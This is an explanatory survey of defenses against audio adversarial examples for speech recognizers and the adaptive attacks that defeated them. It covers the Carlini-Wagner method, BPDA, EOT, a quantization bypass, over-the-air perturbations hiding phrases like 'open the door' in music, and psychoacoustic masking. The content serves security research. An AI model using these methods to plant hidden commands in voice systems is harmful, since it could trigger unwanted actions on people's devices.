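# Defenses and detectors for audio adversarial examples, and the adaptive attacks that tested them

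## Audio adversarial examples and what an adaptive attack is

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The model may do automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, or speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. Home assistants, conference transcription, telephone surveillance and voice log-ins depend on such models. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe the standard worry that a clip that sounds harmless to people in the room could make a home assistant carry out a bank transaction or unlock a door.

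A defense can stop an attacker who ignores it but fail against one who designs the attack around it, so the two kinds of attack need separate names and separately reported results.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. Speech recognizers commonly take 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 (a signed 16-bit value). A typical recognizer of the late 2010s turned them into text in five steps:

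1. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech, and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies.
2. The recognizer cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, usually about 20 milliseconds long.
3. For each frame, a Fourier transform measures how much of the sound lies at each frequency. A mel filter reweights the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, a logarithm compresses the intensities, and a cosine transform keeps the few numbers that carry most of the information. Engineers call the result mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).
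4. A neural network reads these features and outputs, for every frame, a probability for each character and for a special blank symbol.
5. A decoder turns that grid of probabilities into a sentence.

The decoder needs some care, because attackers aim at it. Many frame-by-frame sequences stand for the same text: the decoder merges repeated characters and then deletes blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase is therefore a sum over every sequence that reduces to it, where each sequence has the product of its frame probabilities. Take two frames, each with probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. The text "a" can arise as a-a, a-blank or blank-a, and its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The CTC loss (for connectionist temporal classification, the training method) is the negative logarithm of this number:

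CTC-loss(x, p) = −log Pr(p | x)

for a recording x and a phrase p. A greedy decoder takes the single likeliest sequence and reduces it. A beam-search decoder weighs many sequences at once and usually finds a better sentence.

Whisper, a widely used open model, instead writes one text token after another. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) attacks Whisper through the cross-entropy of those tokens, and uses the CTC loss only for a second recognizer, wav2vec 2.0. Speaker verifiers share the first stages of the pipeline but have no decoder, and they output a score for the claimed speaker.

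A defense can act at three points. It can change the input before recognition, for example by compressing, filtering or denoising it, which needs no retraining. It can change the training, typically by including adversarial examples; Prescott and colleagues note that this takes more computation and usually helps only against perturbations like those in the training set. Or it can add a separate detector that accepts or rejects the recording, leaving the recognizer unchanged.

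### Measuring the perturbation

Write x for the original recording and δ for the perturbation, the signal the attacker adds. The L∞ distortion is the largest change to any single sample, max |δᵢ|. It is easy to compute, but a change of 100 means one thing in a shout and another in a whisper. Relative loudness corrects for that by comparing peaks on a logarithmic scale:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

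Suppose the perturbation peaks at 100 and the recording at 10,000. The perturbation's level is 40 dB and the recording's is 80 dB, so the perturbation's relative loudness is −40 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 dB is about a factor of two.

Many recent papers scale samples to the range from −1 to 1 and write the bound as ε. An ε of 0.001 is then about 33 in 16-bit units. Prescott and colleagues also scale each clean recording to a peak of 1, so their bound of 0.001 corresponds to −60 dB and their largest bound, 0.02, to −34 dB.

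Both measures use only peak levels. A single click and a steady hiss can therefore get the same score, and one loud word in the recording can make the whole perturbation score as quieter than it sounds in the pauses. Neither measure accounts for psychoacoustic masking, in which one sound keeps another from being heard. Abdullah and colleagues point out that no adequate measure of audible distortion existed for this work, so the decibel figures are best for comparing attacks on similar recordings and are weaker evidence that listeners would not notice the perturbation.

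### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the field's reference attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked Mozilla's open implementation of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network trained with the CTC loss. They assumed full access to its weights and fed the altered file directly to the model, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

What the attacker wants is the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ equals a chosen phrase t. That condition is all-or-nothing and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the attack replaces it with the CTC loss for t. Minimizing the peak directly also fails, since the search tends to oscillate around a solution. The attack therefore minimizes the squared size of the perturbation and holds the peak under a separate ceiling τ:

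minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c sets how much the target phrase counts against quietness. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a generous ceiling τ.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective backward through the network and the spectral features, down to every individual sample, and adjust δ.
3. Once the transcript matches the target, lower τ and resume from there.
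4. Stop when no solution fits under the ceiling, and keep the last one that worked.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from the Common Voice dataset and chose ten incorrect target phrases at random for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. The attack succeeded on every pair of recording and target. The perturbation's mean loudness relative to the recording was −31 dB, which means its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is almost a fifth of the recording's. Each extra character in the target phrase made the perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder.

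The CTC loss is a somewhat inefficient objective because it keeps rewarding changes to letters that the model already transcribes as the attacker wants. Using a loss that stops rewarding changes to a character once it scores higher than the alternatives reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, though these examples reliably worked only against the greedy decoder. Making classical music transcribe as speech took about −20 dB of distortion, while making speech transcribe as nothing took less than −45 dB. Erasing words therefore takes much less distortion than planting them, and a defense tested only on planted phrases may miss the easier attack.

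These examples were also fragile. *Audio Adversarial Examples* reports that slight random noise destroyed the target transcript even when ordinary speech was still transcribed correctly, and that no example worked after being played through the air. The procedure explains much of this, because it lowers the ceiling on the perturbation until the system only just transcribes the target phrase, which leaves no margin. Almost any processing will break a recording tuned this way, so a defender who tests only for that has measured only how little margin the attacker left.

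### What a defense is supposed to achieve

Papers on defenses use the word "success" for at least four different things:

- The system recovers the true transcript. Word and character error rates (WER and CER) measure this: the edits needed to turn the output into the words actually spoken, divided by the length of the true text in words or characters.
- The attacker's phrase does not appear. The output may still be nonsense. Under an exact-match rule, one wrong letter is enough to defeat the attack on paper.
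- The system rejects the recording. A detector has to do this without turning away too many ordinary recordings, so its false alarms matter as much as its catches.
- The attack becomes audible. The attacker can still win, but only with a perturbation loud enough for a listener to notice.

A targeted attack must produce one chosen output, while an untargeted attack need only cause an error. This is why a defense can block an attacker's phrase without recovering the true transcript. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, and that a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones. Attackers therefore make the strongest claim by succeeding at targeted attacks, and defenders by resisting untargeted ones. The choice is less clear in speech. Carlini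 and Wagner dismissed most untargeted errors as useless, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains an attacker little. That is fair for a voice command, but less so for a person who wants to keep a surveillance system from transcribing a call.

A claim about any of these goals needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim without one cannot be falsified. The limits on an audio attacker include the permitted distortion, the number of queries to the system, and whether the sound reaches it as a file, over a telephone line, or from a loudspeaker in a room. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they see the weights and gradients, to black-box access, where they can only query the model or attack a substitute.

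Carlini and colleagues say the attacker should also know the defense. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything except a replaceable key is public. A defender may keep fresh random draws secret, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from, but may not rely on hiding the fact that the system compresses its input.

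Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that examples made by gradient-based optimization almost never transferred from one speech model to another, even between two copies trained separately on the same data with the same settings. They thought white-box results overstated the practical danger, since attackers rarely see the weights of a commercial assistant, and urged researchers to concentrate on attacks that already worked in black-box settings. However, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs learned speech features instead of adding noise to the waveform, and reports that audio optimized on the small version of Whisper transfers strongly to recognizers behind several defenses. The attack's stated goal is to induce transcription errors, so the results don't show that a chosen phrase transfers as easily, but they do show that a defense against small additive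 perturbations covers only part of what an attacker can do.

### Adaptive attacks and masked gradients

Let f be the recognizer and g a defense that transforms its input. In a non-adaptive attack on a recording x, the attacker ignores g and searches for a perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ) produce the target phrase. The result is tested against the defense, as f(g(x + δ)), only after the search is finished. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for a δ that makes f(g(x + δ)) produce the target phrase from the start. If the defense is a detector, the adaptive attacker looks for a recording that produces the target phrase and also passes the detector's test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker designs the attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defense.

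Many defenses seem to withstand the obvious attack, which follows the gradient of f(g(x)). This is often due to gradient masking, where the attacker's gradients are useless although adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for models that lack useful gradients, and got around them by attacking a substitute model and transferring the results. Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of nine image defenses from a single conference, and they distinguish several causes. A rounding step has no usable gradient. A random step gives a different gradient on each run. A long chain of repeated computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

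A defense may be masking gradients if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well. Another sign is an attack that falls short of 100% success with no limit on loudness, when the attacker could simply replace the recording. A defense that appears to survive such an attack has most likely made the optimizer fail without fixing the underlying weakness.

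### BPDA: attacking through a step without a gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defenses that use steps such as rounding. For example, if a defense rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256, samples of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,024. Most small changes have no effect on the output, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it makes no progress.

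BPDA exploits the fact that the defense has to leave speech intelligible, so its output stays close to its input: g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real defense forward and pretends, on the way back only, that it did nothing. In the simplest form, with x̂ for the current recording:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Here f stands for the recognizer together with the attacker's loss. One step of the attack goes like this:

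1. Pass the current recording x̂ through the real defense to get g(x̂).
2. Run the recognizer on g(x̂) and compute the loss for the target phrase.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to g(x̂).
4. Apply this gradient to x̂ itself, as though the rounding step had slope 1.

In the example, the recognizer receives 1,024, and the gradient may point toward a larger value. The attacker raises the original sample, 1,000, by a small step. The defense still outputs 1,024 at first, but after enough steps the sample passes 1,152 and the output becomes 1,280. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

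The general version replaces any step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, again only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes were far less effective or failed, because the attacker then optimizes against the approximation instead of the actual defense.

*Audio Adversarial Examples* describes an early adaptive attack on speech recognition. The attack treated MP3 compression as the identity on the backward pass, and the resulting examples kept their target transcript after compression but needed about 15 dB more distortion. That would raise a typical perturbation from the original mean of −31 dB to about −16 dB, or about 16% of the recording's peak.

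### EOT: attacking through randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with chance. If a defense adds fresh noise to each recording, a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed optimizing the average outcome over the whole distribution T of transformations t. They developed the method for images and objects that must fool a classifier from many angles, and it carries over to any random step whose distribution the attacker can sample:

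∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker draws n new random transformations t₁ to tₙ, averages the gradients computed through them, and updates the recording. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradient specific to one draw and keeps the parts that help against most draws. The attacker can use the same method for recordings played in a room, drawing simulated echoes and background noise instead of the defense's random transformations. When a defense both randomizes and rounds, the attacker averages BPDA gradients.

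Athalye and colleagues observe that EOT generally requires a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of transformations. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, making the adversarial examples survive random noise at −30 dB raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly a factor of three in amplitude.

### Why non-adaptive results count for little

Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. For example, MP3 compression and added noise both look like complete defenses against minimal audio adversarial examples, but an attacker who plans for them can succeed with a perturbation about 10 to 15 dB louder. Only the adaptive attack reveals the size of this increase, which may be a real gain for the defender if it makes the attack audible.

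Even an attack that uses BPDA and EOT can make a defense look stronger than it is. Prescott and colleagues tested neural codecs, learned compressors that replace each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a codebook, then repeat this on what is left over. At ε = 0.005, a non-adaptive attack on undefended Whisper drove the word error rate to 77%. With the codec EnCodec in front and a combined BPDA and EOT attack, the rate was 7%, close to the 5% on clean speech without a codec. But the attack had made little progress on its own objective, because it treated the codec as the identity and so ignored which codebook entry the codec picks. The researchers then replaced the hard choice of entry with a weighted average that favors the nearest ones, and sharpened the weights as the attack went on. They used this average only during optimization. Tested against the real codec, the new attack caused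 substantially more errors at low and medium numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of the codec setting that had looked best.

An adaptive attack can therefore fail either because the defense works or because the attack was poor. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the search for a good attack, since each defense requires its own loss function and its own way around the obstacles. The measured robustness of a defense is an upper bound on its true robustness and can only fall as attacks improve.

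## Compression, resampling, quantization and filtering

A simple way to protect a speech recognizer is to degrade every recording slightly before recognition while keeping ordinary speech recognizable. Compression, resampling, quantization and filtering all do this, and they can be applied before any model. Some detectors apply the same operations and compare the transcripts before and after, and some speaker verifiers also use them. In the defenses below, the recognizer just transcribes the altered recording.

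### What each operation throws away

MP3 coding splits sound into frequency bands, uses a model of human hearing to estimate which components will be masked by louder ones nearby, and uses few or no bits to encode them. These components may include a quiet adversarial perturbation. Adaptive Multi-Rate coding (AMR), a mobile-telephone format, fits each short stretch of sound to a model of the human voice and transmits only the model's settings, so it alters any sound unlike a voice.

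Downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz halves the number of samples, so the recording can represent only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. Interpolating back to 16 kHz does not restore the higher frequencies. A band-pass filter also removes frequencies, but the defender chooses both the lower and upper limits. Speech stays intelligible after either operation, while a perturbation that relied on the removed frequencies loses part of its signal.

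Quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a step q. If q is 256 and the attacker has changed each sample by 5, most samples still round to the value they would have had without the attack. About one in fifty crosses a rounding boundary and changes by 256 instead of 5. The recognizer therefore receives scattered large jumps that bear little resemblance to the perturbation the attacker designed.

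Local smoothing replaces each sample with the average or the median of its neighborhood. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the neighborhood as the sample plus K − 1 samples on either side. With K = 4, the neighborhood is seven samples, less than half a millisecond of sound. Averaging weakens fast oscillations, and the median discards isolated extreme values.

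### Overfitting to the frames

Some adversarial examples break even when a transformation removes nothing from the audio. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples of silence, a twentieth of a second, to the start of four recordings made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepSpeech produced the target phrase exactly when no silence was added, but with most other amounts its transcript differed from the target by up to 30 character edits.

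DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, and the perturbation was fitted to one particular division of the audio into frames. A shift of 160 samples changes which samples fall in each frame, which weakens the attack. A shift of 320 or 640 samples restores the original division, and the attack becomes effective again. Dörr and colleagues found the same periodic pattern, with a period of 512 samples, in published adversarial examples against Lingvo, a different recognizer.

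Dörr and colleagues adapted the attack to withstand changes in alignment. At each optimization step, the attacker adds 320 samples of silence, split at random between the start and the end, computes the gradient, and discards the part that belongs to the silence. A thousand steps cover about 306 of the 320 possible alignments on average. With the same distortion limit as before, three of the four new examples produced their target phrase at every offset, and the fourth was off by at most one character.

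An attacker can therefore defeat a random shift with almost no effort. Shifts also make other results harder to interpret. MP3 encoders usually add padding at the start of a file, and unless the decoder trims it, the recording reaches the recognizer shifted. Part of MP3's apparent effect on minimal examples may come from that shift rather than from hearing models.

### Compression against attackers who ignore it

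Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) presented *ADAGIO*, a demonstration tool that lets a user attack a recording, compress it, and compare the transcripts. To test compression as a defense, they attacked DeepSpeech on the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, with five random target phrases for each. The attack produced the exact target 92.45% of the time without compression and never after MP3 or AMR compression.

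The word error rates are less impressive. On attacked recordings, the rate was 129% without a defense, 78% after MP3 and 67% after AMR (it can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors). Compression had removed the attacker's phrase, but most of the true words were still transcribed incorrectly. On clean speech, compression raised the error rate from 37% to 40% with MP3 and to 49% with AMR.

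In *ADAGIO*, Das and colleagues assumed a non-adaptive attacker because an adaptive attack "is prohibitively slow and often does not converge." This reason is weak, because *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the source of *ADAGIO*'s attack, had already reported an adaptive attack that worked against MP3 with about 15 dB more distortion. The attack is slow, taking about an hour per example on one graphics card even without an encoder in the loop. But an attacker can prepare a recording once and play it many times, and a search that fails to converge may only need a better gradient. The earlier test did not include AMR, so its score against an adaptive attacker remained unknown.

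MP3 does less against a larger perturbation. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, used an untargeted attack that takes a single gradient step. They applied it to the spectral features that ESPnet, an open speech toolkit, reads, and then converted the altered features back into sound. For the model trained on uncompressed speech, the character error rate went as follows:

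- 17.8% on the original recordings
- 70.5% on the altered features
- 62.2% after conversion back into sound
- 57.4% after MP3 compression at 24 kilobits per second

Andronic and colleagues report a relative reduction of 19% for this model, but they measure from the altered features, and the conversion accounts for more than half of the drop. MP3 itself contributed about five points. Compression also made speech with ordinary noise harder to recognize. With white noise 10 dB below the speech, it raised the error rate from 32.7% to 51.2%. Andronic and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that MP3 acts specifically on adversarial noise. The higher error rate is also a drawback for any recognizer that has to work in noisy rooms.

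In *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), the defender adds the perturbation. The system plays website visitors adversarial speech that people can understand but a bot's speech recognizer cannot. To pass, a bot has to clean the audio. The study tested MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus compression on 500 clips, and none of them helped the bot much. Quantization gave the bot its highest success rate on most recognizers.

### Simple transformations, measured on the same files

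Yang and colleagues compared several operations on 50 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 volunteer recordings from Common Voice. They attacked DeepSpeech with the target phrase "this is an adversarial example" and ignored the defense when making the attack. The table gives word error rates against the true text, in percent.

| Operation | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked |
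|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 102.8 | 27.5 | 95.9 |
| Median, K = 4 | 3.6 | 35.1 | 27.0 | 73.6 |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 11.8 | 41.2 | 31.2 | 69.6 |
| Rounding, q = 128 | 3.2 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 75.9 |
| Rounding, q = 256 | 3.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 70.7 |
| Rounding, q = 512 | 12.0 | 25.1 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Rounding, q = 1,024 | 30.7 | 36.6 | 62.4 | 70.0 |

On LibriSpeech, rounding to multiples of 256 removes most of the errors in attacked speech and raises the error rate on clean speech by only half a percentage point. On Common Voice, the same setting raises the clean error rate by 15 points and still leaves seven in ten words wrong in attacked speech. At q = 1,024, the clean and attacked error rates are nearly equal because rounding that coarse destroys the speech along with the perturbation.

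The recognizer's language model, which favors likely word sequences, corrected some of the transcription errors. Without it, the error rate on attacked LibriSpeech recordings after rounding to 256 was 48.6% instead of 29.1%.

The operations did best on a much easier problem, where Yang and colleagues tested a classifier that only has to recognize single commands such as "yes" or "stop", against an attack that changed no sample by more than 5. Rounding each sample to the nearest multiple of 256 cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1% and restored the correct label in 63.8% of cases, while accuracy on clean commands barely changed. One would expect this result, because the perturbation was at most about one-fiftieth of the rounding step.

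### How the adaptive attacks work

Yang and colleagues then attacked each operation with knowledge of it. Quantization is the instructive case, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and yet the attacker does not have to approximate it. Write the defense as

Q(x) = q · round(x / q)

and add to the recording a perturbation made only of whole multiples of q, written qδ with δ in whole numbers. Adding a whole number before rounding gives the same result as adding it afterward, so

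Q(x + qδ) = q · round(x / q + δ) = Q(x) + qδ

The perturbation passes through the defense untouched. A sample of 1,000, for instance, rounds to 1,024 when q is 256. Add 256 to it, and 1,256 rounds to 1,280, exactly 256 higher. The attacker can therefore drop the rounding from the problem and solve

minimize ‖qδ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + qδ, t)

with the target phrase t and the constant c as in the original attack. This is the objective Yang and colleagues give. The recognizer actually receives Q(x) + qδ, so an attacker who wants exact gradients can use the rounded recording in the loss. One difficulty remains, since gradient descent produces fractions and δ must be whole. But the attacker now does that rounding and can handle it with BPDA or any other method for whole-number problems.

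The other operations are simpler to attack. Averaging is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it directly. For the median, the attacker passes the gradient to whichever sample was the median of its window, much as max-pooling layers in neural networks pass it to the largest value. For downsampling, the attacker optimizes only the samples that the defense keeps.

Yang and colleagues ran these attacks on 50 recordings from each dataset. Loudness is relative to the recording's peak, and the last column converts the Common Voice figure into a share of that peak.

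| Defense | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Loudness, LibriSpeech | Loudness, Common Voice | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | – | – | −36.06 dB | −35.65 dB | 1.7% |
| Average, K = 4 | no rate given | no rate given | −25.64 dB | −25.12 dB | 5.5% |
| Median, K = 4 | 98% | 96% | −23.58 dB | −23.42 dB | 6.7% |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 92% | 90% | −21.42 dB | −20.91 dB | 9.0% |
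| Rounding, q = 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.02 dB | −9.48 dB | 34% |

On Common Voice, the attacker had to make the perturbation 11 to 12 dB louder to defeat smoothing and about 15 dB louder to defeat downsampling. The latter is close to the increase needed to survive MP3 compression in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. Defeating rounding required a 26 dB increase, which is a twentyfold increase in amplitude.

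The grid partly explains that. The smallest nonzero change the attacker can make is 256, which is already −32 dB relative to a recording that peaks at 10,000. To reach a mean of −9.48 dB, the attack must have changed some samples by several steps of 256, or the recordings must have been quiet, or both. Quiet recordings would also explain why rounding damaged clean Common Voice speech so much more than LibriSpeech.

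An attacker could also succeed with less distortion than −9.48 dB. In the example above, the attack added 256 to the sample of 1,000, but adding 153 would have been enough to make it round to 1,280. Trimming the perturbation in this way at every sample would leave the recognizer's input unchanged and weaken the perturbation overall, though its peak would fall little, since some sample usually needs nearly the full step.

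### Attacks built to survive a loudspeaker

An attacker may not need to know which of these operations the defender uses. Sound that travels from a loudspeaker to a microphone loses some frequencies, picks up echoes and noise, and arrives at an arbitrary frame offset. A perturbation that survives this has already withstood distortions similar to filtering, smoothing and resampling.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, built such perturbations against DeepSpeech with three additions to the Carlini-Wagner attack:

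1. A band-pass filter confines the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce.
2. The optimization averages over echoes drawn from 615 recorded impulse responses, each of which describes how some room turns a brief click into a trail of reflections.
3. Random noise goes on top, to imitate the background and the equipment.

They hid three phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second clips of music and played each result ten times from half a meter away. For all six combinations, they found a perturbation that worked every time. The music's power exceeded the perturbation's by between 0.2 dB, where the two are about equally strong, and 13.4 dB. Accepting success in half the attempts allowed a quieter perturbation in every case.

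Without the echoes, using only the filter and the noise, the phrase "hello world" was still recognized, but the perturbation had to be stronger than the music, with music-to-perturbation ratios of about −4 dB instead of 9.3 and 11.8 dB. Every other partial combination failed.

Downsampling to 8 kHz would remove almost none of this perturbation, because it keeps the band below 4,000 Hz. Averaging over seven samples is mathematically a very short echo, and the attacker has trained against hundreds of longer ones. Yakura and Sakuma did not test either defense, but they did broadcast the clips over FM radio and record them from a portable receiver, a chain they had not simulated. The same six perturbations again worked every time.

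A perturbation that survives being played in a room may not survive rounding or downsampling. Yang and colleagues tested 25 files from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in popular songs and that they describe as working over the air. Rounding to 256 cut recognition of the hidden command from 100% to 4%, or one file in 25, and downsampling cut it to 8%. The sample is small, and these files may not have been the ones built for playback, because the paper also calls CommanderSong an attack on files fed directly to the recognizer.

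When Dörr and colleagues played their files from ten centimeters away, offset training brought the transcripts closer to the target, but they were still on average about 18 to 30 character edits away from targets 22 to 51 characters long. Invariance to frame alignment seems necessary for an attack to survive playback, but it is far from sufficient.

### Has a defense failed if the attack is loud?

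Every transformation that Yang and colleagues attacked adaptively failed to keep the attacker's phrase out of the transcript. Whether a transformation makes the attack audible depends on the operation and the listener.

Yang and colleagues consider the louder perturbations tolerable to the ear because almost all of the earlier Carlini-Wagner examples lay between −15 and −45 dB. That range describes how much distortion the attack needed, and nobody had established it as a limit of hearing. Both mean distortions for rounding, −11.02 and −9.48 dB, are louder than that range. At −9.48 dB, the perturbation's peak is about a third of the recording's, and listeners would probably notice it beneath speech.

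Listeners can, however, notice a perturbation without recognizing the command it hides. Yakura and Sakuma played each of their six successful clips to 25 people recruited online. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad telephone line. Nobody heard the hidden phrase, and even when given a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one. The perturbations were strong, with average amplitudes ranging from a fifth of the music's to nearly equal to it. But music masks noise better than a single voice does, and these figures come from power ratios, which don't convert directly into the peak levels in Yang and colleagues' table.

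The 26 dB therefore helps somewhat when a person checks the audio and treats odd noise as suspicious, as a moderator might with an uploaded file, but very little when a home assistant hears a video in an empty room. The defense can also make transcription less accurate. On LibriSpeech, rounding to 256 made the attack 25 dB louder and added half a point of word error, a better tradeoff than downsampling. On Common Voice, it added 15 points, more than most products could accept.

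### Neural codecs

Prescott and colleagues tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with 2 to 32 codebooks, against untargeted attacks on LibriSpeech. When the attacker ignored the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

The table shows Whisper's word error rate in percent, which was 5.3% on clean recordings with no codec. The codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second, except MP3, whose minimum is 8. The first row gives the results of an ordinary attack on the undefended model at each strength ε.

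| Codec | Non-adaptive, ε = 0.001 | BPDA and EOT, ε = 0.005 | BPDA and EOT, ε = 0.01 | BPDA and EOT, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 38.5 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 95.5 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

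MP3 compression halved the errors when the attacker ignored it, but gave no protection at the two higher strengths once the attacker adapted. The attacker only had to treat the encoder as the identity on the backward pass, which had also been enough for Carlini and Wagner in 2018. With wav2vec 2.0 as the recognizer, heavy MP3 and Opus compression raised the error rate even against the non-adaptive attack, from 10.1% with no defense to 17.5% and 16.7% respectively.

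The three neural codecs' apparent success against the adaptive attack may be due to masked gradients. In the table, EnCodec's error rate was lower against an attacker who knew about the codec and could use ε = 0.005 than against one who did not know about it and had a fifth of that amplitude. The version of the attack that modeled the choice of codebook entries also did more damage. Even that version used one fixed schedule for every codec, so its results are not a worst case either.

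An earlier version of the study, *Trade offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026), concluded that the gains persisted under adaptive attacks. The later version attributes much of that apparent robustness to poor optimization. Opus has not been tested as rigorously, since its middling scores come from the attack that proved too weak for the neural codecs. The stronger attack works through codebooks, so it does not apply to Opus.

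The attacks in all of these experiments aimed only to cause errors, with perturbations between −80 and −34 dB, so the results do not show how loud a perturbation would have to be to get a chosen phrase through a neural codec. Researchers have begun using such codecs to build targeted attacks. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) attack language models that take sound as input, optimizing the perturbation inside a neural codec to make it survive compression.

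## Psychoacoustic filtering

Psychoacoustic filtering is a defense that deletes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, using the kind of hearing model that MP3 encoders use to save space. The defender then trains the recognizer on the filtered audio. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr et al., 2021) is such a system built on Kaldi, an open toolkit in which a neural network scores the speech sounds in each frame and a separate statistical model assembles them into words.

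### Masking and the hearing threshold

The hearing threshold is the lowest level at which people can hear a sound. In silence, it is lowest at a few thousand hertz and rises steeply toward both ends of the hearing range. Other sounds raise it further. In frequency masking, a loud sound makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. In temporal masking, a loud sound masks quieter ones that follow it at the same frequency, because hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. To a much smaller degree, it also masks sounds that come just before it.

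Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a full procedure for frequency masking:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and measure the power at each frequency with a Fourier transform. One frequency in one window is a time-frequency cell. Scale the levels so that the loudest cell in the window stands at 96 dB.
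2. Find the maskers. These are local peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main hearing range into 24 bands that match the ear's ability to separate frequencies.
3. Estimate how much each masker hides at every other frequency.
4. Add up the power of these individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet. The sum is the hearing threshold for that cell.

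For step 3, let P be the masker's level in decibels, b its position in Bark, and Δb the distance from the masker to the other frequency. The individual threshold is

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b + S

where S = 27 · Δb below the masker (Δb is negative there) and S = (−27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0)) · Δb above it.

A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (about 8.5 Bark) hides sounds below about 52 dB at its own frequency. The threshold is 32 dB one Bark higher, near 1,165 Hz, and 25 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. Without the tone, both thresholds would be 3 or 4 dB. An attacker could therefore add a 30 dB component at 1,165 Hz that people would hear easily in silence but miss next to the tone.

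### Hiding a command below the threshold

The Carlini-Wagner attack caps the perturbation's peak, so the same ceiling applies in a pause and in the middle of a loud vowel. Qin and colleagues replaced the cap with a penalty on every cell where the perturbation exceeds the hearing threshold of the original recording:

penalty = average over cells of max(perturbation level − threshold, 0)

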